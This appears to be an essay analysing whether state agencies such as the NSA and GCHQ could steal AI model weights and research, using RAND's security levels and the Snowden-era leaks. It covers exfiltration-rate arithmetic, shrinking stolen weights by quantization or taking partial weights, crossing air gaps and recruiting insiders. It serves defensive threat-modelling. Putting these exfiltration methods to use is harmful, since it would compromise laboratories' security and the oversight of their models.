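An intruder with a fast connection could finish copying a model's weights before anyone read the first alarm. At 100 kilobits per second, the copying would take years, which would give the laboratory time to notice, and the model might be obsolete by the end. In one of RAND's examples, a server that holds the weights can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying a terabyte would take about 285 years.

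The real margin is smaller because a thief does not need a perfect copy. RAND's SL5 would let no more than 50 gigabytes a month leave an isolated network by any means, including disks and paper. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 20 months to steal. If the model stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief could cut this to 4 bits with only a modest loss of quality, reducing the model to 250 gigabytes and the time to five months. RAND also thought that a quarter of the weights of some models might be enough to be dangerous. A quarter of the compressed weights would be about 63 gigabytes, which could be taken out in little more than five weeks.

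RAND therefore advises laboratories to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its actual size. It also proposes a stricter limit for network connections at SL4, perhaps 5 percent of the weights a year. For a one-terabyte model, that limit is 50 gigabytes a year, so the 63-gigabyte theft would take 15 months.

Such a strict limit is hard to combine with selling access to the model. A server that sends customers 2,000 tokens a second, at about four characters each, would send roughly 250 gigabytes of text a year, five times the limit. This helps explain why some of RAND's experts thought such limits would severely harm legitimate use. Output limits are much easier to apply to a model that the laboratory keeps for its own research.

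Algorithmic insights have no natural "size defense", as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it. They can be found in email attachments, chat logs, researchers' local notebooks, drafts of papers and abandoned experiments. At a transfer speed that would make stealing the weights take 2.5 years, a thief could copy a researcher's whole email archive in nine days, and the most important message in it almost immediately. The NSA took Huawei's email archive and source code, so it has already stolen this kind of material from a large technology company.

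### The case for success and the case against

An agency could have years to work inside a laboratory's network. GCHQ was inside Belgacom's for about two years, and RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups remain undiscovered for years. The agency could also try several routes and combine them, for example by using a supplier's account to enter the network and a zero-day to move through it. If it had seven independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one working would be about 52 percent (1 − 0.9⁷). In practice the chances are not independent, and a failed attempt may alert the laboratory to the next one.

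Isolating a network from the internet helps, but attackers can still reach it. RAND cites research that identified 17 sets of malware, all suspected to be the work of states, that used USB devices to reach disconnected networks over a 15-year period. One of its experts said that tests on classified networks, which are supposed to be cut off from the internet, found unintended connections about 300 times a year.

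Ladish argued that most state attacks are never detected, because most names on the NSA's leaked target lists are not publicly known victims. But a name on a target list does not prove that the agency got in, and a victim that discovers an intrusion may keep quiet about it.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the old successes would carry over:

- The NSA and GCHQ files are more than 13 years old, and companies have fixed many of the weaknesses in them.
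- The victims were not expecting these attacks. Belgacom's staff took the symptoms of GCHQ's malware for an email fault. A leading AI laboratory has read the leaks and hires people who have worked against states, and in some cases for them.
- No published file shows an agency taking terabytes from an isolated system. The NSA's Lebanese operation produced about a ten-thousandth of a terabyte. The tap on Google and Yahoo collected far more, but those companies were sending the data past the agencies' equipment themselves.
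- Top-priority operations are rare. Ladish suggested that SL4 might be enough for a company that was number 400 on China's list. He expected the leading AI companies to be much nearer the top.

The leaks weaken the third point. Two insiders, Joshua Schulte and Harold Martin, may each have taken tens of terabytes of secret data, Schulte from an isolated CIA network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts worried most about attacks through people. An agency that could recruit or deceive the right employee might need to do much less hacking. The revealed methods therefore seem most likely to obtain research and internal messages, and least likely to obtain the complete weights of a model on an isolated network with strict output limits.

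### What an agency could do and what it would do

Whether the NSA or one of its partners would try depends heavily on where the laboratory is.

The NSA is not allowed to deliberately target an American company without specific authorization. MUSCULAR's official targets were foreign users, so the legal reasoning behind it would hardly cover stealing an American laboratory's weights, when the laboratory itself would be the target. An agency also has little reason to risk being caught breaking in if it can obtain a model more easily. The government can ask for access, pay for it or try to compel it, and the NSA has already said it wants access to all AI models. RAND lists access approved by a company's own leaders among the ways weights can get out.

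GCHQ's position is different because an American laboratory is a foreign company to Britain. British law allows GCHQ to act for the country's economic well-being, among other purposes, although it needs a warrant to hack. Politics is probably a stronger restraint than the law. GCHQ has received money from the NSA and depends on its intelligence, and it could lose a great deal if the Americans caught it stealing from one of their most important companies. GCHQ is the domestic agency for Google DeepMind, which has an American owner but is headquartered in London.

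By custom, the Five Eyes countries generally do not spy on one another, but there are exceptions. The Guardian reported in November 2013 on a 2005 draft NSA directive that would have let the agency target people in partner countries without those countries' consent. It was unclear whether the NSA had adopted the directive.

Allies outside the Five Eyes have much less protection than members. Western agencies targeted Belgacom in Belgium and Gemalto, which had its headquarters in the Netherlands, although both countries belong to NATO and the EU. A French or German AI laboratory would have little reason to expect different treatment.

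The American promise not to steal trade secrets for American companies does not bind America's partners. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how Australian agents, posing as aid workers, bugged East Timor's cabinet room in 2004 during negotiations over oil. The agents targeted a government rather than a company, but they did it for a share of revenues worth billions of dollars.

The NSA faces the fewest restraints against a Chinese laboratory. Companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights of their main models, so the agency would not always need to steal them. It would more likely want unreleased models, research plans and evidence of work for the military, much as it wanted to know about Huawei's ties to the Chinese state.

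RAND's estimates, which mostly assume a foreign attacker, understate what a laboratory's own government could do. The government's agencies may be able to enter the building openly, order the phone company to help or put legal pressure on employees. Encryption and output limits protect little if the laboratory must hand over the keys. The laboratory's safety from its own government therefore depends mainly on the law and on how far officials obey it.

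American law and Five Eyes customs do not restrain China or Russia, so the leaked files are most useful to an American laboratory as a guide to what such rivals might do, especially since Chinese groups have already copied some of the NSA's tools.
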